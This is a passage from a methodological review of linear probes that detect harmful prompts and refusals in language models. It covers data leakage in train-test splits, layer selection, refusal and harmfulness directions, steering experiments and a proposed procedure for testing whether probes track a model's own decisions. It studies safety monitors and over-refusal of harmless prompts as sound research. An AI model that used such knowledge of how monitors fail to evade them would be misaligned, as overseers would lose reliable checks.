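where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

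Consider four prompts:

- A: "How do I pick a lock?"
- B: "How do I pick the lock on a front door?"
- C: "How do I get through a front door without a key?"
- D: "How do I paint a front door?"

These distances between them are invented for illustration:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | – | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | – | – | 0.45 |

A and B merge first. Whether C joins them depends on the linkage rule, which defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of prompts, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.

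| Linkage rule | Distance from {A, B} to C | Clusters at a threshold of 0.3 | Clusters at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.25 | {A, B, C}, {D} | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Average | 0.35 | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Complete | 0.45 | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |

With average or complete linkage at 0.3, B could go into training and C into the test set, even though they are only 0.25 apart. Only single linkage guarantees that no pair closer than the threshold ends up in different splits. However, it can build long chains of prompts in which each resembles the next but the two ends have little in common. If one chain contains most of the dataset, a 70/15/15 split becomes impossible. A high threshold can cause the same problem with any linkage rule.

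Collu and colleagues don't report which linkage rule they used or how many clusters it produced. They tried many settings and chose the final ones by inspecting the clusters by hand. Inspection can show whether the prompts in a cluster belong together, but it is poorly suited to finding related prompts in different clusters, because a dataset of almost 10,000 prompts has about 50 million pairs.

A better check is to measure, after the split, the distance from each test prompt to its nearest training prompt. *Refnd* (2026) made a similar check on protein data and found that one clustering method had not fully enforced its similarity limit. Reporting a probe's accuracy separately for test prompts with close and distant neighbours would also show how much those with close neighbours contribute to the score.

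Matching exact words is not enough to find paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checked several prompt collections for overlap with its training data, partly with embeddings from MPNet, the kind of model that Collu and colleagues used. Few AdvBench prompts shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data, but about 15% counted as paraphrases (a cosine distance of 0.15 or less), above the study's 5% limit for including a collection.

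### What the clusters miss

Collu and colleagues rewrote their prompts before splitting them, so a prompt and its rewrite stay together only if the clustering groups them. This probably worked for close paraphrases. In the paper's example, "How can I create" becomes "Identify a way to create" and the rest of the request stays the same. But the embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so a looser rewrite, or a new request that borrows part of the original, could fall outside the threshold.

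When one version of a prompt is in the training data and another is in the test data, the effect on the probe's test score depends on their labels. If the labels match, memorizing the first version helps the probe classify the second, which raises the score. If the versions share most of their words but have opposite labels, memorization can cause the probe to misclassify the second and may lower the score. Splitting the original prompts into training and test sets first, then rewriting them within each set, would avoid both problems.

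The clusters also don't separate the source collections, so AdvBench, Alpaca and the other sources can all appear in both training and test data. A probe can therefore still use a collection's style as a shortcut, and such cues can be strong. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier predicted the labels of 400 prompts with an AUC of 0.993, even though prompts with the same main text were never split between training and test data. The average was 0.515 with shuffled labels. Word counts also reached 0.993 on the study's refusal dataset, where prompt length alone gave 0.799.

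No train-test split can reveal a wrong labelling rule if both sets were labelled by that rule. A probe that has learned the rule will score perfectly on the test set even if the target model behaves differently. Prompts from a new collection would not expose the error either if researchers labelled them by the same rule, so they would need the target model's own responses to find it.

Removing borderline prompts before the split counts as leakage under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition if the claim covers borderline cases too. They cite a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test set no longer represented the population it made claims about.

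### Stricter ways to split

Researchers can group prompts by something other than the distance between their embeddings. All the designs below leave errors in the labelling rule untouched.

| Design | What stays on one side | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered split | Prompts with similar embeddings | Loose rewrites, source style |
| Grouping by original prompt | A prompt and all its rewrites | Similar prompts written separately, source style |
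| Leave one type out | All prompts on one topic or of one kind | Source style |
| Leave one dataset out | All prompts from one collection | Prompts that collections copied from one another |

Grouping by original prompt requires only a record of which prompt each rewrite came from. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) kept rewrites with their originals and also kept together other near-duplicates, meaning prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, such as the words in two prompts, divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. They used real-world datasets only for testing.

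Translations of a prompt, like paraphrases, should not be split between training and test data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested probes on each of eight scenario types in turn, after training them on the other seven. It ran the Chinese and English versions separately, so that a probe could not train on a translation of a test scenario.

Holding out a type of prompt tests whether a probe can handle a new kind of request, but the result depends on how much that type differs from those in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a text classifier on types of jailbreak that it had not seen in training. The classifier was less likely to detect types that differed more from the others. Holding out a more common type also left fewer examples to train on, so novelty may not explain all the differences in detection.

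Holding out a whole dataset is the only design that removes its house style from training, but it requires at least two datasets for each class. In the data from Collu and colleagues, all the original harmless prompts come from Alpaca, so a researcher would have to add another harmless source before holding Alpaca out. Holding out HarmfulQA and CategoricalHarmfulQA together would also be safer, because they share a lead author.

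### How much the split changes the score

Near-duplicates do not always have a large effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a probe for false answers on questions about scientists, with several questions about each person. Its AUC was 0.917 with a random split and 0.908 when all the questions about a person were on the same side of the split.

The difference was larger in some tests of text classifiers that sort purchases into categories. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that random splits overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points compared with splits that kept identical item descriptions together. On one dataset, a small language model was 54.0% accurate on descriptions that also appeared in training and 29.6% accurate on new ones. Part of this gap may be because common items are easier to classify. The grouped splits kept only identical descriptions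 together, so near-duplicates could still have raised their scores.

Duplicates can also appear in the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) averaged activations over whole responses, and some short or formulaic responses produced identical vectors. A random split put copies in both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by matching them. Keeping each set of duplicates on the same side of the split removed the problem.

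Leakage can change which classifier looks best, because a more flexible classifier can often memorise more. On *Refnd*'s protein data, a neural network clearly outperformed a linear model with a random split, but the linear model was slightly better on average with the strictest split. A comparison between linear probes and neural-network probes could be biased in the same way.

For prompts, the larger drops come from holding out whole datasets. The drop in AUC that Fomin found on Llama-3.1-8B also occurred in three other models:

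| Model | AUC, random five-way split | AUC, each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The official test sets that six of the datasets provide did not help. The AUC on Llama was 0.997 on these test sets because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. When Fomin held out a dataset, the drop in accuracy varied widely. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

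Some of the drop in AUC may occur because a different probe scores each held-out dataset, while the AUC ranks all the scores together. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. This matters much less in a random split, where the probes have nearly the same training data. But differences in scoring between probes cannot explain the falls in accuracy on individual datasets, which averaged 12.5 percentage points across five datasets that contain both classes.

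Related datasets can make even this test too easy. Fomin's probes flagged 71.1% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts when he held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. Prompts from the two datasets produce similar activations, so training on one had helped the probes flag the other. For jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point.

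Exact copies of a prompt can also appear in different datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had duplicates in other datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves the copies in the training data, so the scores on benign prompts may be slightly too high. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removed duplicates within and between datasets before testing classifiers on unfamiliar collections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checked finished detectors for overlap by searching their published training data for the opening characters of each test attack.

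One held-out dataset is rarely enough to compare two methods. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two detectors in 12 tests, each time training on one dataset and testing on another. One detector was more accurate in eight tests, with an average advantage of only 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who ran only one of the 12 tests could have concluded that either detector was better.

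Collu and colleagues don't report their probes' accuracy with a random split or with a held-out dataset. The existing prompts and activations would be enough to measure how clustering, or holding out any of the harmful collections, affects accuracy.

### Choosing the best layer on the test set

Collu and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best block by its test accuracy introduces bias. For a rough upper estimate of that bias, suppose that the probes at all 14 blocks in the first half of Llama-3.2-3B had a true accuracy of 99.0%. On 1,500 test prompts, each would make 15 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If their errors were independent, the best of the 14 would make about 9 errors and appear to be 99.4% accurate. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring blocks tend to get the same prompts wrong. It could explain a few tenths of a percentage point,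 but not the rise from 89% at block 1 to 99% at block 10.

Collu and colleagues could have avoided the bias by using their validation set to pick the best block, then reporting that block's accuracy on the test set. Mishra and colleagues chose the layer for their linear probes by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and holds out each one in turn.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) defends choosing the layer on the evaluation data by arguing that the bias must be small, because AUC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. That limit is not very reassuring, since 0.08 is about as large as the drop on Llama when Fomin held out each dataset. The same layer was best in every model but one, which is stronger support for the choice because it would be unlikely if the differences were mostly noise.

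Layers that perform alike on familiar prompts may differ on unfamiliar ones. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the Llama probes averaged 71.6% accuracy on the held-out data at layer 19 and 82.3% at layer 27. The best layer also varied by dataset. Fomin used the held-out scores to choose layers for Gemma and the Qwen models, so even the held-out scores for those models are slightly optimistic. A cleaner method would hold out one dataset for the final test, then choose the layer by holding out each of the remaining datasets in turn.

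### Folds that share training data

Researchers sometimes treat the scores from cross-validation as independent experiments, which makes the average look too precise. In five-fold cross-validation, any two probes share three-quarters of their training data. If each fold's score has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the average over k folds is

σ² × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ]

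With five folds, a σ of 2 percentage points and a ρ of 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating the folds as independent would give 0.9 points. Repeating the procedure with new random seeds doesn't solve this, because it adds no new prompts.

Processing the data before dividing it into folds can cause a separate error. *PRISM* (2026) examines the common step of subtracting each class's average activation, calculated over all the data. Suppose one class has five examples, each described by a single number. After the subtraction, the five numbers add up to zero, so if the held-out example is 2, the other four must average −0.5. The held-out example and its own class's training average are then on opposite sides of zero, so a classifier that picks the nearest average will tend to get it wrong and can score below chance. The same step can push other classifiers above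 chance. In *PRISM*'s tests, a neural-network control that should have scored 0.5 reached 0.63 on one model and 0.78 on another. Calculating the averages from the training folds alone prevents this bias.

Test prompts may not be independent either. Suppose a test set of 1,500 prompts consists of clusters of four similar prompts, and the correlation between a probe's errors within a cluster is 0.5. The set then provides about as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 600, independent prompts. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole clusters instead of single prompts when they calculate a confidence interval.

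The difference is much greater for claims about new datasets. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.912 is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, because the calculation treats about 105,000 prompts as independent. Yet accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an average of 80.6%. Treating each dataset as one observation gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval for average accuracy on similar datasets is 72% to 89%. Even this is probably too narrow, because the 17 probes shared most of their training data.

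## Separating the content of a prompt from the model's decision

A probe may detect the target model's own decision or only the kind of prompt that most models refuse, and even a strict split between training and test data cannot show which. To tell the two apart, researchers need prompts that the model refuses or answers contrary to what their content suggests. A simple formula shows which part of a refusal they need to isolate.

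### Three parts of a refusal

Let P be the probability that model m refuses prompt x. Its logit, ln(P / (1 − P)), is the number that the sigmoid function turns back into P. We can write the logit as a sum of three parts:

logit P = b(x) + a(m) + c(x, m)

Here b(x) is the prompt's general tendency to draw refusals, and a(m) is the model's overall strictness. The interaction c(x, m) is the remainder, such as a model's unusually strong tendency to refuse prompts about medicines. To make the three parts unique, we require a to average zero across models, and c to average zero across prompts for each model and across models for each prompt.

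In this invented example, model A is strict (a = 1) and model B is lenient (a = −1):

| Prompt | b | c for A | c for B | A refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 6 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Borderline question about medicines | 0 | 2 | −2 | 95% | 5% |
| Borderline question about picking locks | 0 | −2 | 2 | 27% | 73% |

Model A is stricter overall, but model B is more likely to refuse the question about locks. A difference in overall strictness cannot produce this reversal by itself, so it must come from c.

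A provenance label depends only on x, so it is the same for every model. With these labels, ideal probes trained on A's and B's activations would make identical predictions. The activations may still contain information about c, but training never rewards a probe for using it. Labels from a reference model train the probe to predict the reference model's c, which does not help it predict the target model's.

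A probe that learns the right c does fit target-model labels better, but only slightly if most prompts are clear-cut. For a model of average strictness (a = 0), changing c from −2 to 2 raises the probability of refusal from 12% to 88% when b is 0. When b is 6, the same change raises it from 98.2% to 99.97%, so the label would hardly ever change.

### Harm and refusal at two positions

If a model represented harm and refusal the same way, no dataset could help a probe tell them apart. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models represent them differently. The paper studies chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the user's own text (the end of the request) and the last of the closing markers (the end of the template). With a chat template, Collu and colleagues would have probed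 the end of the template.

Leaving out the closing markers made the models refuse fewer AdvBench prompts. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The models may therefore compute part of the refusal decision while processing the markers. But a prompt without the markers is an unusual input, and might disrupt the models in other ways.

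Next, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful prompts that a model refused, and of harmless prompts that it answered, to get two centres for each layer and position. They scored other activations by which centre was closer:

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

They applied this score to prompts where content and behaviour conflict. Some were harmful prompts that the model had answered. Others were harmless prompts that it had refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. On average, they fell as follows:

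| | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

Prompts grouped by content at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by behaviour began in early layers, which gives some support to the idea that a model's decision forms early. In Llama 2, it appeared only in later layers.

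These averages hide a lot of variation. The same team built a harm classifier from the activations at the end of the request. It recognised 93.9% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Since the models refused almost everything in AdvBench, the researchers took harmful prompts that the models would answer from another collection, SORRY-Bench. Those prompts may resemble harmless ones because they are milder. That could explain some of the grouping at the end of the template, but not why the same prompts group differently at the two positions.

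#### Steering a model's answers

The steering experiment provides stronger evidence because it changes the activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. The two were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2 (cosine similarity of about 0.1). When added to the activations of harmless prompts, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. Because both directions caused refusals, refusals alone could not show that they do different things.

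To separate a prompt's content from the model's decision, the researchers added a question after each prompt, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If the model judges the prompt harmful, it has to answer with an agreeable word, while a tendency to refuse should still favour "No".

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. If both directions represented a single quantity, they should have changed the answers in the same way. However, the refusal direction may represent little more than a negative opening to the reply, and the researchers describe it as mainly a surface-level signal.

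All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team cautions that larger models may differ. The team also detected refusals by matching phrases. Any refusals this method missed would especially matter here, because the experiment depends on finding harmful prompts that a model really answered.

Even so, these results suggest that information about refusal is available at the position Collu and colleagues probed, although a probe could have predicted their labels without using it.

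### Matched prompts and matched training

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic and wording by building sets of four closely matched prompts. One set asks how to find a phone number:

- for a character in an invented novel, which a model should decline because it cannot know the answer;
- for a named neighbour, which it should decline to protect privacy;
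- for the Library of Congress, a control for the question about the character;
- for the apartment building's management office, a control for the question about the neighbour.

Language models wrote and screened most of the prompts. The researchers then tested 269 complete sets on six models and kept the 213 where every model refused both prompts it should refuse and answered both controls.

They also tried to control for training history. Developers may teach a model to decline unanswerable questions and harmful requests at different stages, using unpublished data, which could create differences between the two kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in the same way, first on unanswerable questions and then on safety data from *FalseReject*. The six models are the three originals and their tuned versions. The control is only partial,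 because each tuned version keeps whatever its original had already learned.

In the figures used to check the training, the original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 96% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The studies graded refusals differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap on plainly harmful requests.

#### What the two kinds of refusal share

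Son and colleagues computed a direction for each of the two kinds of refusal by subtracting the average activation of the controls from that of the refused prompts. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79.

They also report that the part of each direction along a shared direction had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity of the two directions, because the shared direction lies midway between them. If their cosine similarity is s, the length must be √((1 + s) / 2). Even two directions at right angles would give 0.71.

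The team then trained linear probes to tell each kind of refused prompt from its controls, and tested them on both kinds. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training prompts | Tested on safety refusals | Tested on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals and controls | 81.6–86.1% | 80.5–86.3% |
| Knowledge refusals and controls | 58.0–63.1% | 94.7–96.2% |

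The most informative result is that safety probes also worked on knowledge refusals. Asking for a fictional character's phone number is harmless, so a probe that detected only harm should have done no better than guessing. The safety probes apparently detected something the two kinds of refusal share.

That shared feature might still be in the text. The instructions for writing controls encouraged using public institutions and official contacts for both kinds of prompt. The refused prompts tend to name a private or invented target instead. A probe could learn this difference without detecting refusal. Training a text classifier on the safety prompts and testing it on the knowledge prompts would show how much of the transfer comes from wording.

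The safety probes were also far less accurate on their own kind of prompt than the 99% that Collu and colleagues reported, although every model had refused all the safety prompts and answered all their controls. Matching the prompts probably removed some easy cues. But the scores could also have been lower because each probe had only 426 prompts for both training and testing, or because the researchers chose the layer based on the similarity of the two directions rather than the probe's accuracy.

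#### Where the two kinds separate

The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues applied the logit lens there and found that the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions distinguished words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Adding the directions to the activations of control prompts raised refusal rates strongly in the tuned Llama but only weakly in the tuned Gemma.

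A probe on late layers may be detecting the first words of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a clear case in Qwen3-1.7B. On questions about events after the model's training cutoff, its probe for knowledge refusals beat a baseline based on question features by 9.6 percentage points. The probe's direction favoured the words that began nearly all of the refusals.

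Son and colleagues found the same similarity between directions and the same uneven transfer in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The results also held for Qwen3.5-9B on 125 matched examples based on XSTest. But the study cannot separate one model's decisions from another's. The researchers dropped 56 of the 269 sets (21%) because at least one model did not respond as intended. All six models made the same decision on every remaining prompt, so c never changes a label.

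### Decodable harm and evidence for refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm and refusal in different ways. For harm, they trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For refusal, they applied the logit lens to an activation h and compared the scores z of words typical of refusals, R, with those of words typical of compliance, C:

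RES(h) = ln Σ e^(z_r) − ln Σ e^(z_c), with r in R and c in C

For example, if the refusal words have a total probability of 0.6 and the compliance words 0.2, RES is ln 3, or about 1.1. The change in RES after an attention or MLP step measures how much that step pushes the model towards refusal words.

The team compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. In all 18 pairs, post-training increased the extra push towards refusal that the MLP steps gave on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. It also moved this extra push later in the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contributions in base models and 64% in chat models. Post-training did not systematically make harm easier to decode.

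This comparison is close to the base-model test proposed earlier to explain high accuracy in early layers. It confirms that probes can decode harm before a model has learned to refuse. However, Weng and colleagues probed the outputs of individual steps rather than the full residual stream, and they did not use the dataset from Collu and colleagues. They also gave the base and chat models prompts in different formats, although the increase in the MLP push remained in all six pairs they retested with identical inputs.

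In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, probes could detect harm throughout the chain of thought, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. The push towards refusal, as measured by RES, was weak during the reasoning and rose sharply just before the visible answer. RES depends on the word lists researchers choose, but the same rise appeared with three other lists on two of the models.

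Weng and colleagues also tested the connection between harm and refusal by intervening. They ran models on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and copied attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one. Then they repeated this while restoring the original outputs of later MLP steps. The table gives refusals of 100 harmless prompts, with reasoning turned off:

| Model | No change | Attention outputs copied | Attention copied, MLP outputs restored |
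|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first two models, the attention steps seem to supply information that later MLP steps turn into a refusal. Copying attention outputs had no such effect on Qwen3.5-9B, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

Harm scores and refusal are related even among safe prompts. In three models, the safe XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused had higher average harm scores than those it answered, though lower scores than AdvBench prompts. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused prompts looked harmless overall. A harm probe could therefore predict some false refusals without detecting the model's decision to refuse.

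### Comparing predictions with each model's own refusals

To study c, researchers need several models' responses to the same borderline prompts. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, collected such responses from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The dataset has 300 base requests on ten topics, at five levels of harm. Each request also has two paraphrases, making 900 items per model. (The paper gives a total of 3,754 data points, although four models with 900 items each would make 3,600.)

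Each model first predicted whether it would refuse an item, then received the item again in a new conversation. Gondil scored each prediction against that model's own response. Predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama. When a model refused some versions of a request and answered others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%, depending on the model and on which response was more common.

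The assigned harm levels were a poor guide to whether models would refuse. Gondil reports that models refused only 0.3% of the requests designed to be borderline, and 57% of those one level higher. A researcher who used the "borderline" label to find contested prompts would have found almost none.

The study also claims that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with one response to each of three versions of a request, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the study could hardly have found a rate near 50%. Even a model with a 50% chance of refusing each version would give three matching responses a quarter of the time and appear completely consistent.

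The results also depend on how refusal is defined. Gondil counted a response as a refusal if it declined mainly or completely. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

A model could predict its refusals well just by judging how harmful a request looks. Scoring each model's predictions against the other models' refusals would help test this. If GPT-5.2's predictions matched Claude's behaviour as well as they matched GPT-5.2's own, they would not be evidence that GPT-5.2 has special knowledge about itself. The recorded responses should be enough for this comparison, but they cannot replace a probe experiment, which needs activations that Gondil did not collect.

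### A test on prompts where two models disagree

Suppose models A and B respond differently to 120 of 1,000 prompts. A alone refuses 60 of them and B alone refuses the other 60. Any rule based only on a prompt's content makes the same prediction for both models, so on each of these 120 prompts it is right about one model and wrong about the other. A rule that predicts A's response correctly on 70 of them therefore predicts B's correctly on the remaining 50.

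If the rule is right on all 880 prompts where the models agree, it scores 930 out of 1,000 on B, or 93%, even though it scores only 42% on the contested prompts, which is worse than guessing.

Suppose researchers train one probe on A's activations and refusals, and another on B's. The two probes can make different predictions for the same prompt, so their correct predictions can add up to more than 120. But two text classifiers can do this too. If A tends to refuse questions about medicines and B questions about locks, a classifier trained on A's refusals can learn to flag "dose", and one trained on B's can learn to flag "deadbolt". The classifiers have then learned part of the formula's c from the text.

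These invented scores show why researchers need both comparisons:

| Method | Right about A, of 120 | Right about B, of 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for both models | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Two text classifiers | 85 | 80 | 165 |
| Two probes, first possible result | 86 | 81 | 167 |
| Two probes, second possible result | 105 | 102 | 207 |

Both pairs of probes beat the single rule, but the pair that scores 167 barely improves on the text classifiers. Only a result like 207 would suggest that the activations contain information about each model's decision that the text classifiers could not extract.

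The even split between the models' refusals matters because an uneven split would let researchers predict many refusals without looking at any prompt. If A alone refused 100 of the contested prompts and B alone refused 20, predicting that A refuses everything and B answers everything would be right 100 times for each model, or 200 times out of 240. That score would come from a(m), not c. With a 60–60 split, the same predictions would be right 120 times out of 240.

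#### A precedent from factual questions

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar test on answer correctness. They trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B answers a question correctly, some from its own activations and others from those of Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B. They repeated this with each of the other two models as the target.

On ordinary test sets, probes using a model's own activations usually predicted its success little or no better than probes using another model's activations. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. The researchers then scored the probes only on questions where the two models had different results. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small but statistically significant advantage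 of about 5% in every comparison. This advantage grew from the early to middle layers onwards. On maths questions, there was still no advantage.

The probes were trained on all the questions, not just those on which the two models disagreed. With only the disagreements, one model would have been right whenever the other was wrong, so a probe could have succeeded by reversing the other model's result.

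Part of the advantage may arise because the other model's activations mislead the probe. On these questions, any sign in the activations that the other model succeeded points to the wrong answer. A text classifier would be a more neutral comparison because it has no results of its own.

### A procedure for refusals

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but none of the studies above combines them to test refusals.

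1. **Collect prompts without filtering them by any model's response.** They should include many borderline requests, since plainly harmful ones provide almost no information about c. Son and colleagues' matched sets would be a good start if researchers also kept those on which models disagree.

2. **Draw at least ten responses from every model to every prompt.** For 1,000 prompts and two models, this means generating and grading 20,000 responses. Gondil collected one response to each of three wordings, which mixes the effect of wording with random variation. The system prompt should be the same as when the researchers record the activations.

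3. **Calculate a refusal rate for each model and prompt.** A prompt could count as contested if one model refuses at least eight times out of ten and the other at most twice. If both models really refused half the time, single responses would disagree on 50% of such prompts by chance, but this rule would count only about 0.6% of them as contested. Prompts with intermediate rates still belong in the training data.

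4. **Train one probe per model on its own refusal rates.** Howard and colleagues trained probes on seven models' own refusals, but used one greedy response per prompt. Following Ashuach and colleagues, training should include all kinds of prompts. Cross-validation that keeps similar prompts together would give every prompt a prediction from a probe that had not trained on it. Researchers should choose the layer using only the training folds.

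5. **Train text classifiers on the same labels and folds.** The classifiers should include a strong one based on embeddings as well as word counts.

6. **Score clear and contested prompts separately.** The contested set should contain equal numbers of prompts that only A refuses and that only B refuses. With 120 such prompts, two probes that guessed independently would be right 120 times in total on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. A total of 125 would therefore mean little. Researchers should also resample clusters of prompts to check whether the probes' lead over the text classifiers could be due to chance.

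7. **Repeat the training with shuffled labels.** Shuffling labels across all the prompts should bring the AUC down to about 0.5. Son and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both used controls of this kind. They can reveal errors in the procedure, but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the text.

A further control would target c directly. For each prompt, the researcher tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the two models' refusal rates before training and scoring. The swap barely affects clear prompts and leaves contested prompts contested, but the labels no longer indicate which model refused. The total on the contested prompts should then fall to about 120. Son and colleagues similarly swapped the two kinds of refusal within their matched sets to test whether the directions were more alike than expected by chance.

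Comparing the probes with the text classifiers at every layer would show where the probes first become more accurate than the classifiers on contested prompts. This would show whether the high accuracy that Collu and colleagues found in early layers could reflect an early decision by the model.
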